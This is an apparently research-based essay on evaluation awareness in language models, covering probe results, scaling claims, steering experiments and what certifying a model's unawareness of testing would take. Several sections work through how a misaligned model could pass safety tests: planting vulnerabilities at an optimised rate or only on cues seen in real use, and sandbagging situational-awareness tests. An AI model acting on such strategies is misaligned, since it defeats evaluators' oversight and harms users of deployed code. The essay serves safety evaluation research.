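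An AUROC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify prompts from a dataset that separates format from purpose. Gemma3-1B-Instruct had the best AUROC, 0.622, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classified 41.7 percent of the prompts correctly. Qwen2-0.5B ranked the prompts less well, with an AUROC of 0.530, but classified 57.3 percent correctly. The choice of metric therefore changes which model looks more aware.

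### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the standard probe procedure to 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They recorded how far the AUROC of the best layer on the SAD prompts was from 0.5. They report that this distance follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

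distance = *k* · *N*<sup>α</sup>.

They hope to use the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but they give no value for α. The law also can't hold indefinitely, since the distance can never exceed 0.5.

The evidence for the law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, whose signal did not grow with size, because other researchers had reported benchmark data in Qwen's training data. Their text names only ten other models: five sizes of Gemma-3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. The largest Gemma-3 model departed from the trend. Using the distance from 0.5 also counts a probe as successful when it ranks prompts the wrong way round. GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template (the markers placed around each message) than with two alternatives.

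Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family, including Qwen, in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Manek also asked each model to classify the same SAD prompts. The table gives the depth of the best layer, which is near 0 for the first layers and near 1 for the last.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
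|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
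| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the signal goes both up and down in Qwen 2.5 but only down in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.025, so the drop from the 3B to the 7B Qwen model is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the 14B and 32B models could be. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal. Its accuracy when asked was close to that of guessing, but it gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the prompts.

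Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the SAD prompts. When given the first 60 percent of a prompt, none of them reproduced much of the rest. This result weakens the reason for excluding Qwen, though the models may still have read about AI testing in general.

#### Where the signal peaks

In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent a test more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible in early layers.

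The result for Qwen 2.5 14B suggests that the direction can separate the two kinds of prompt simply because they contain different tokens. This model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, and before the first layer these are just the tokens' starting vectors, which carry no information about the rest of the prompt. The two texts in each training pair differ at that point only in the answer letter, so the direction can only represent the difference between the letters A and B. If Manek numbered the layers as described, a direction unrelated to testing reached an AUROC of 0.754.

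The location of the peak is also hard to reproduce. Nayan and colleagues used nearly the same recipe on SAD prompts and closely matched Manek's results for the two Llama 3.2 models. But in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, they found the peak in layer 4, whereas Manek found it near the last layer. If the AUROC has several peaks of similar height across the layers, a small change in the set-up can make a distant one the highest. Neither a universal power law nor a general shift towards earlier layers has good support so far.

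### Thirty-seven models and six measures

Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of evaluation awareness on 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They first asked the models to classify 500 chat transcripts. Qwen3-14B did best, with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators, and 24 models did significantly better than chance. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 with a tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first made no reliable difference.

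The scores fell when Nayan and colleagues switched to Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose independently. Gemma2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. The best score, 0.622, came from one of the smallest models, while Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, which is further below 0.5 than the best score is above it. With 5,733 prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain either score's distance from 0.5. More plausibly, each model responded to some feature of the text that happened to correlate with purpose, positively or negatively.

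#### Probes that survive rewriting

Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe for Gemma2-9B-Instruct on SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions of other prompts. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5 percent on the original prompts to 33.8 percent under the most damaging alteration, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the alterations disrupted the model's answers but left its internal representation intact.

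However, two of the three altered versions began every prompt by stating that the assistant was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". With this sentence, the model's accuracy rose by 5 to 28 percentage points on test prompts and fell by 53 to 57 points on real messages. Nayan and colleagues kept the original labels, so a model that believed the sentence would have been marked wrong for classifying real messages as tests.

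The probe's success may also have little to do with recognition, because the alterations added text but left the original prompt in place, including the words that distinguish the two groups. Noël's classifier, which used only words, reached 0.993 on SAD prompts. Another kind of probe, based on average differences, stayed near chance in this experiment, so the result depends on the choice of probe. It also comes from a single model.

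#### Steering one layer or several

Steering a single layer changed the AUROC for classifying transcripts by at most 0.017 in three models. In a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues steered layers 4, 9 and 15 together towards "evaluation", and the AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552. With a random vector of the same strength, it was 0.685. Part of the effect resembles a lower threshold for calling a transcript a test. The steered model labelled 85 percent of the tests and 83 percent of the real conversations as tests, up from 79 and 67 percent before steering.

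The same intervention raised the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by the same amount. Accuracy on MMLU and on school mathematics fell by no more than 3 points, so the steering did not badly damage the model.

The single-layer and multi-layer experiments used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of layers made the difference. Steering the other way lowered the AUROC to 0.601, but a random vector lowered it almost as far, to 0.608. Nayan and colleagues also decomposed a probe direction in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder. No feature had a cosine above 0.20 with the direction, and most of the features that differed strongly between tests and real use seemed to reflect formatting. They call this part exploratory.

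#### Do the measures agree?

Nayan and colleagues tested whether six experiments measure one underlying ability by reducing each experiment to a single number per model and correlating these numbers in pairs. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. The transcript classification score had a rank correlation of −0.18 with the format-controlled score and −0.11 with the best probe's AUROC. They conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three largely separate abilities or properties.

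This may be right, but about 35 models are too few to establish it. With a sample that size, a measured correlation of −0.11 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.2. Noise in the measures also pulls correlations towards zero, and the earlier results suggest that format strongly affects several of these measures.

Models that classified transcripts better changed their response to harmful requests less when the surrounding description changed, a significant correlation of −0.79. The correlation held after controlling for model size and among instruction-tuned models alone. This counts against the worry that models that recognise tests will adapt to them most, though the correlation could arise because better training improves both classification and consistency.

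These correlations compare models with each other. Heidari and colleagues compared prompts within a model and also found little agreement, in their case between a probe and what the model wrote. The two kinds of comparison can give different results, because models with stronger probe signals might mention tests more often even if the probe could not predict which of their responses would mention one.

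### Recognising a test and acting on it

Part of the disagreement may arise because some measures concern whether a model recognises a test and others concern the effects of that recognition. According to Donnelly and colleagues, *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by Changling Li and colleagues, separates how recognisable a test environment is from a model's tendency to act on recognising it. In the associated dataset, EvalAwareBench, harmful requests come with added cues that researchers can switch on or off.

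A difference in behaviour alone can't separate the two. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and changes its behaviour in a share *e* of the cases it recognises. Its behaviour will then differ between testing and use in a share

*r* × *e*

of cases. A difference of 6 percent could mean that the model recognises 60 percent of tests and acts on a tenth of them, or that it recognises 10 percent and acts on most of those. In the first case, removing cues from the tests could help a great deal. In the second, the tests are already hard to recognise, and the greater concern is what the model does when it recognises one.

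An experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer recognition from behaviour. They gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different descriptions added. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. If compliance depended mainly on whether the models believed they were being tested, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Both raise the question of whether the situation is a test, so the models may have responded to the mention of that question. They may also have become more careful because both statements suggest that their response matters.

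#### Two propositions about tests

Remarks like "this is a test question" can also vary separately from remarks like "someone is evaluating me." Donnelly and colleagues used a judge to count both kinds. In a check of 50 traces, the judge agreed with a human annotator on all 50 for the first kind and 46 for the second.

The difference is clear in SG-Bench, a safety benchmark with several formats. When Qwen3.5-27B received harmful requests directly, 13.0 percent of its traces mentioned an intent to evaluate and none mentioned a test question. When the same requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the figures rose to 29.5 and 6.0 percent. In a multiple-choice version, where the model had to pick the safe response, 1.0 percent of traces mentioned an intent to evaluate and 3.5 percent mentioned a test question. Jailbreaks seem to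 trigger suspicion of the user in the traces, and lettered options seem to trigger associations with exams.

A detector that adds the two together could give the same score to a model that suspects its user and one that only recognises the format. The marker that Donnelly and colleagues trained into a model followed format cues much more closely than cues about the user.

### Graded and context-indexed sets

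One way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to keep the degrees. Let *a*(*p*) be the degree to which a model is aware of a primitive proposition *p*, and give any compound formula φ the lowest degree among the primitive propositions in it:

*a*(φ) = min {*a*(*p*) : *p* occurs in φ}.

In the example, "I am being tested" has degree 0.4 at the end of the question and the proposition about mitochondria has degree 0.9, so their conjunction has the lower of the two, 0.4. The negation "I am not being tested" also has degree 0.4. For any threshold on these degrees, the resulting set is generated by primitive propositions and satisfies symmetry. A threshold on the model's confidence would break symmetry.

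A graded set makes explicit knowledge harder to define, because the original definition requires a yes or no about awareness. Either explicit knowledge must also come in degrees, or the definition must bring back a threshold. The degrees of awareness must also share a scale. A score of 0.6 from two different probes may not mean equal awareness, and no one has a set of known cases to calibrate the probes against.

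A compromise is to use two thresholds. Suppose a proposition is in the set if its score is above 0.7, out if it is below 0.3, and undecided in between. "I am being tested" is then undecided at both points in the example. This avoids giving a verdict that a small change in the score would reverse, but it may leave the most important cases undecided.

The set can also depend on context, just as Halpern and Rêgo's awareness function A(*s*) depends on the state *s*. For a language model, the relevant state includes the prompt *x* and the text *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> that the model has written before step *t*. Donnelly and colleagues formalise recognition as a function *E*(*x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) that is 1 if the model recognises an evaluation at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The moment of recognition is the first step at which *E* equals 1.

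The strength of the signal depends heavily on the position at which it is measured. The best probe that Donnelly and colleagues tried predicted the marker on WildChat with an AUC of 0.794 just before the model began to reason, but only 0.640 at the start of the reasoning. The signal also varies by layer. For Gemma3-12B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.810 in the best layer and an average of 0.506 over all layers. A full index would therefore include the layer, so a model with 64 layers would have 64,000 sets for a response of 1,000 tokens.

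Getting one answer per response requires combining these sets. The union includes a proposition if it appears in any of them, so a long response has many chances to produce a false positive. The intersection includes a proposition only if it appears in all of them, so it misses cases where a model recognises for one sentence that it is being tested and then returns to the task. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, "I am being tested" is in the union of the two sets but not in their intersection.

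Finally, researchers could define a separate set for each use of the information, much as Fritz and Lederman separate the meanings of "aware". One set could contain what the model can report, another what influences its refusals, and another what affects how hard it tries. An evaluator who studies refusals could then focus on the second set. However, "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" would no longer have a single answer. After the student's question, "this is a test question" might be in the set for reports but not in the set for refusals, while "I am being tested" might be in neither.

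## What it would take to certify that a model is unaware of being tested

When a model passes a safety test, its developer may want to guarantee that the model did not recognise it as a test. The guarantee would form part of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues point out that evaluations are the main evidence in the industry's safety cases.

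Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on a related claim. DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because it lacks either the stealth of a top human or sufficient situational awareness. Six outside reviewers examined the argument for three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours that DeepMind's situational awareness tests measure, but weak support for the claim that the models would lack basic situational awareness in deployment.

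DeepMind's claim is about a model's ability to recognise tests. A model without this ability would also be unaware of being tested, but most current models have it to some degree. A developer would therefore have to show that a model with this ability did not use it in particular runs.

### What each definition would require

A certificate of unawareness denies that "I am being tested" (*p*) is in the awareness set, so its content depends on the definition:

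| Definition | What the certificate asserts | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability, linear probes only | No linear probe separates tests from real use | The network uses a non-linear encoding |
| Decodability, any decoder | No function of the activations separates them | The model suspects a test on every input |
| Causal use | No state that encodes *p* changes the output as its meaning predicts | The activations contain the information, but nothing uses it |
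| Availability | No state that encodes *p* is open to report and many other computations | One narrow reflex responds to tests, as in Volkswagen's cars |
| Question-answering | The model does no better than chance when asked | The model hides its verdict, or responds to a cue it cannot report |

The certificate for unrestricted decodability is the strongest. Let *Z* be 1 for tests and 0 for real use, and let *h* contain all the activations the network has computed for the input, in every layer and at every position. If no decoder of any kind beats chance, *h* carries no information about *Z*. Later processing cannot create information, so

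*I*(*Z*; *F*(*h*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *h*) = 0.

The output then cannot differ systematically between tests and real use, which rules out both causal use of that information and its availability, since reports are outputs too. Even if asked whether it was being tested, the model could not reliably tell, because it would have to work out its answer from the same activations.

These implications do not hold in reverse. A linear probe can miss information that a later layer still acts on, as in the XOR example. Even when the model fails to answer correctly, a signal it cannot report may affect its refusals.

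An evaluator who wants to know whether a test result will hold in real use mainly needs the causal-use certificate. It is easier to satisfy than a certificate based on unrestricted decodability, and unlike the availability certificate, it rules out the Volkswagen case. But it has to cover every task on which recognizing the test could matter.

### The distance between tests and real use

An unrestricted decoder can use any cue in the text, so how well it can do depends on how much the inputs differ. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs in tests and *Q* the distribution in real use, where an input includes the system prompt, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set *A* of inputs:

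TV = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

A detector in effect chooses a set *A* of inputs to call tests. If tests and real inputs are equally common, its accuracy is

½*P*(*A*) + ½(1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ + ½(*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same limit as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2. Suppose 60 percent of tests and 5 percent of real messages have lettered options, and the two groups are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.55, so no detector can be right more than 77.5 percent of the time. The limit applies to probes, language-model judges and the tested model itself, since all depend on the same input.

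If no two inputs produce the same activations, an ideal decoder reaches the limit exactly. A developer could therefore certify that a model lacks unrestricted decodability only if TV were zero. Even a formatting habit slightly more common in tests would make the certificate false.

Small differences can also accumulate. Srivastava proves that if the distance for one input is TV, the distance for *m* independent inputs from the same source is at most 1 − (1 − TV)<sup>*m*</sup>. With a TV of 0.01, a detector that sees one message can be right at most 50.5 percent of the time, and one that sees 100 messages can be right at most about 82 percent of the time. A model that works on a task for hours, or remembers earlier sessions, may therefore have much more evidence about whether it is being tested than a model that reads a single prompt.

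Nobody can calculate TV for long texts, and classifiers give only a lower bound. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy shows that TV is at least 0.8, but a classifier's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better one might succeed. An AUROC also gives a lower bound, since a TV of *t* allows an AUROC of at most 1 − (1 − *t*)²/2. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the evaluation in 80 percent of UK AISI's pairs, so by this bound, ignoring sampling error, the TV between the two sets of transcripts was at least 0.37. The transcripts include the model's own replies, which may account for part of that distance.

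A small TV would give the evaluator a guarantee about behaviour without any claim about awareness. If the model is the same in both settings, the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most TV. With a TV of 0.01, a model that never planted a vulnerability on test-like inputs could do so in at most 1 percent of real tasks, which still allows 100 vulnerabilities over 10,000 tasks.

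### What identical inputs would leave open

Even if tests and real use were identical, the model might still suspect a test every time. Its suspicion wouldn't distinguish the two, so every detector would score 0.5, as it would if the thought had never occurred to the model. In the logic of awareness, though, *p* would be in the model's awareness set on every input. Models sometimes seem to mistake real use for a test. Given real WildChat messages and no system prompt, the marker model from Donnelly and colleagues added its marker to 7.7 percent of its replies.

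If a model always suspects that it is being tested, it will behave the same way in tests and in real use, so the evaluator can trust the results for as long as the suspicion lasts. The suspicion might end when the model gains a memory, reads about its own release, or encounters something no test would contain.

Kovařík and colleagues show that a strategic model could cause harm even if it could never tell the difference. In their example of a coding model with 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, suppose that a misaligned model values only the vulnerabilities it plants after release. It has to use the same probability *p*<sub>d</sub> of planting one in every task, so it maximises

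(1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>1,000</sup> × *p*<sub>d</sub> × 10,000.

The model's best choice is *p*<sub>d</sub> = 1/1,001. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, and if it does, it plants about ten vulnerabilities. Identical inputs greatly limit the damage, but the model's strategy depends on the possibility that any given run is a test.

#### Cues that appear only in real use

Kovařík and colleagues also examine a model that occasionally sees proof of whether it is being tested or in real use. If proof of real use is common enough, its absence suggests a test, so a misaligned model may do best by behaving well until it sees such proof. A model that does this passes every test, however many there are, and misbehaves only once it has proof of real use.

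Suppose that 5 percent of real tasks contain something that tests never do, such as a working link to a customer's account. TV is then 0.05, and the best possible detector is right 52.5 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet a model that planted a vulnerability whenever it saw such a link would pass all 1,000 tests and then plant about 500 vulnerabilities in 10,000 real tasks. An evaluator who searched the tests for suspicious cues would find none, because the links appear only in real tasks.

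Srivastava proves a general limit for such cases. Let a trigger for unsafe behaviour occur with probability ε in tests and δ in real use, and let *L* be the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1. From *m* random test inputs, no method of estimating the risk in real use can guarantee an average error below

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

When ε is zero, *m* drops out, so more tests don't help. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless it meets the trigger. It therefore describes the worst case and does not estimate how likely such a model is.

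### What a clean record shows

Evaluators could certify an upper limit on how often the model recognises a test, rather than claim that it never does. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they declare a herd free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, so scientists use a sample to calculate how confident they can be that the herd is free of the infection.

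Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model is aware of being tested, and let *s* be the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of those runs that it flags. Each run then has a probability of at least *rs* of being flagged. If the runs are independent, the probability of no flags in *n* runs is at most (1 − *rs*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on *r*:

*r* ≈ ln 20 / (*ns*) ≈ 3 / (*ns*).

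| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 300 clean runs | Upper bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 10% |
| Unknown | None | None |

If a detector's sensitivity is unknown, it could be zero, and a detector that never flags anything would give the same results whether the model was always or never aware of being tested.

The runs must also be independent. If 300 runs came from only three scenarios, and all runs of a scenario had the same result, the evaluator would effectively have three observations. The upper bound would then be 63 percent, even with a perfect detector.

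#### When the detector raises false alarms

Most detectors also flag some runs in which the model is unaware. Let *f* be the share of such runs that the detector flags and *q* the share of all runs that it flags. Srivastava shows how to correct for both kinds of error, which in this notation gives

*r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.5 flags 16 percent of runs. If its false-alarm rate is 10 percent, the estimated awareness rate is 15 percent. If its false-alarm rate is 15 percent, the estimate falls to about 3 percent. A small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore affect the estimate more than hundreds of extra runs would.

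False alarms also make any upper bound less precise. If a detector with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 flags 30 of 300 runs, the best estimate of the awareness rate is zero, but the upper bound is about 8 percent. The bound would be 2 percent if the detector never raised false alarms and flagged nothing. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for such errors by setting how many positive results are still compatible with a low rate of disease.

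A published AUROC doesn't provide *s*, because sensitivity depends on the threshold. If the scores of aware and unaware runs follow two normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches only about 13 percent of aware runs at a threshold that produces 1 percent false alarms.

### Where the sensitivity would come from

To measure sensitivity, researchers need runs in which they know the model was aware of being tested. The usual labels do not show this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that detectors of strategic deception face the same gap, because the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Such labels depend on what a model believes and wants. The workarounds the paper reviews have close parallels for test awareness.

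If researchers label a run as aware only when its reasoning trace mentions a test, a detector could score well just by picking up words about tests. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the aware runs that mention a test and 10 percent of those that don't. Researchers who measured its sensitivity on the labeled runs would report 0.9. If it then flagged none of 300 runs, they would put the upper bound on the rate of silent awareness at about 1 percent, when it should be 10 percent.

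Researchers could instead train a model organism, such as the marker model. Smith and colleagues once hoped that this would solve the problem, but they now think that checking whether training has given a model a particular belief is about as hard as checking what an ordinary model believes. They cite a case study in which training on synthetic documents, a method also used for the marker model, only sometimes implanted the intended belief. A model organism may also have learned a reflex, in which case a detector that worked on it might miss a model that reasons about its situation.

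A third option is to tell the model that it is being tested, but a prompt can change a model's beliefs or only start a role-play. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop that identity. When they gave it invented personas from the MASK honesty benchmark, it nearly always returned to its own identity once told it could stop role-playing. An evaluator who writes "you are being tested" would have to find out whether the model believes this or is only role-playing before using the run as a labelled case.

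Even a well-measured sensitivity applies only to the model it was measured on. Smith and colleagues warn that a deception test that works for one model may fail for another, and that nobody can yet check whether detectors developed on simple cases work on strategic deception. For test awareness, researchers could measure *s* on several model organisms with different base models and training methods, and use the lowest value. This would be more cautious than relying on one organism, but the released model could still fall outside the range. The more basic problem for now is that no detector Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict the marker in even one organism.

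### Alternatives to certifying unawareness

Evaluators care about awareness mainly because it may change behaviour, so it could be enough to show that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Findings differ on how much suspicion changes behaviour. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about evaluation. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

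Showing that behaviour is the same takes more than failing to find a difference. If a model refuses about half of the requests, an experiment with 300 runs in each condition has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the difference in refusal rates. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 runs in each condition.

The experiment must also cover the range of suspicion where the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model behaves well unless it is at least 99 percent sure that its situation is real. Lowering its suspicion of a test from 90 to 40 percent wouldn't change its behavior, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that suspicion has no effect on it.

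The kind of suspicion also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks about a test of the model's capabilities from remarks about a test of its safety. Models refuse more often when they make either kind of remark than when they make none, but the overall rate of remarks can change while the rate of remarks about safety tests changes differently or stays the same. A comparison that combines the two kinds could therefore miss an effect.

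#### Knowledge of how evaluations work

Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) on models that learn in training how evaluations are designed. This knowledge may inflate the models' safety scores even if they never say they are being tested.

One explanation is that the models recognise the tests without saying so. Another is that they have learned a direct response to the kind of scenario that tests contain. For example, a model that has read many descriptions of blackmail tests might decline to blackmail an engineer whenever an email reveals his affair, without considering whether the situation is a test. A certificate of unawareness could then be true, but the score could still overstate how safely the model behaves in situations unlike published tests.

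To detect whether knowledge of evaluation design has inflated a model's safety score, researchers could train two copies of the model and include text about evaluation design in only one copy's training data. They could then compare the copies on familiar tests and on new situations with the same stakes. If the informed copy is safer only on the familiar tests, its knowledge has inflated the score. If it is safer on both, the training may have made it safer in general.

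#### More realistic tests

Making tests more realistic reduces TV, and evaluators can do this without deciding what the model is aware of. They can replay real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and include the cues that real use contains. Kovařík and colleagues add that a company could also reduce TV by restricting the inputs that the released model accepts. A coding assistant that received only standardised task descriptions would be much easier to test realistically than one connected to a company's live systems.

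The behaviours that evaluators most want to test are the hardest to test realistically. An opportunity to blackmail an engineer hardly ever occurs in ordinary use, so its presence suggests a test however realistic the rest of the scenario is. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether advances in AI will improve evaluators' ability to write realistic tests faster than they improve models' ability to recognise them.

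#### Suppressing the signal

The developer can also suppress the signal by steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. If the model then misbehaves more often, as it did in some of Anthropic's audits, the developer has a reason to distrust the original score.

When steering changes nothing, the developer would still have to show that the steered model was unaware of being tested. That requires a detector with a known sensitivity, which the original certificate lacked.

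### Interpretability in safety cases

Nearly all of this evidence depends on reading or changing a model's internal states, and researchers disagree about how far a safety case should rely on such methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, as uniquely able to assess a model's internal cognition, and lists safety cases among its possible uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes applications because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior, and that better interpretability could help.

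Barrett and colleagues give a more specific reason to look inside the model. DeepMind claims that its model lacks a dangerous internal capability, but its tests only measure behaviour on particular tasks. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, Barrett and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance when so much is at stake. They also object that DeepMind did not rule out *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. This is a particular problem for a claim of unawareness, because a model that recognised a test of its situational awareness could fail it on purpose.

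Black-box tests also do little to help find the cause of a failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The test does not show which components failed or how to fix them.

Srivastava gives a formal argument for internal access. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a trigger that no tester could find in a practical amount of time from inputs and outputs alone. A probe that detects the model's internal trigger state on real traffic works without anyone having to find the trigger. If *s* − *f* is 0.5, about 158,000 samples each from tests and real use are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If *s* − *f* is only 0.1, the number rises to about 4 million. Fewer samples might also be enough. But the calculation assumes that *s* and *f* are known, and they are not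 known for test awareness.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to them. One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who look for a deception mechanism and find none may have missed it, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model to be sure. The autoencoders for Claude Opus 4.6 left 20 to 40 percent of the variance in its activations unexplained, and the unexplained part could easily contain a signal about tests.

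A reader of Nanda's post suggested getting around this by running only the part of the model that researchers understand. Another commenter pointed out in reply that existing explanations account for no more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they address. A model reduced to its understood parts would therefore lose much of what makes it useful.

Training might also make internal evidence less reliable. Kovařík and colleagues warn that models could learn to defeat interpretability-based tests, particularly if developers penalise whatever the detector finds. However, they think such tests may be harder to defeat than ordinary benchmarks.

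Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. If a probe and a reader of reasoning traces each caught half of the aware runs, and their misses were independent, they would catch 75 percent between them. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the share of aware runs would then fall from 2 to 1.3 percent. If both missed the same runs, the second detector would add nothing. Showing that their misses differ also requires labelled cases.

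Internal evidence can therefore challenge a claim of unawareness much more strongly than it can certify one. A well-controlled experiment can refute the claim by showing that a test-related signal changes the model's behaviour, even if nobody knows how sensitive the detector is. Failing to find such a signal supports the claim only to the extent that researchers can show they would have found one if it were there.

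### What a defensible claim must state

Nayan and colleagues argue that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness they measure. Barrett and colleagues ask any safety case to define its property, system, environment and period of validity. For a claim that a model was unaware of being tested, a developer would need to state:

- the proposition ("this is a test question" or "I am being tested"), and whether "unaware" means that the thought never arose or only that the model did not believe it;
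- the definition of awareness and, where it involves activations, the decoders, layers and token positions that researchers examined;
- the exact system, including the model version, system prompt, tools, memory and reasoning settings;
- the tests, the real use they are meant to represent, and the highest accuracy that any classifier reached in telling the two apart;
- the number of runs and of independent scenarios, the threshold chosen in advance, the number of flags, and the resulting upper bound with its confidence level;
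- the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the labelled cases behind both figures, and the reasons to expect them to hold for this model;
- the conclusion about behaviour that depends on the claim, and how that behaviour changed when researchers varied the model's suspicion;
- the date on which the claim expires and the observations that would end it sooner, because developers often want their products to have more situational awareness;
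- the remaining doubts, an estimate of the risk they pose, and who has accepted that risk.
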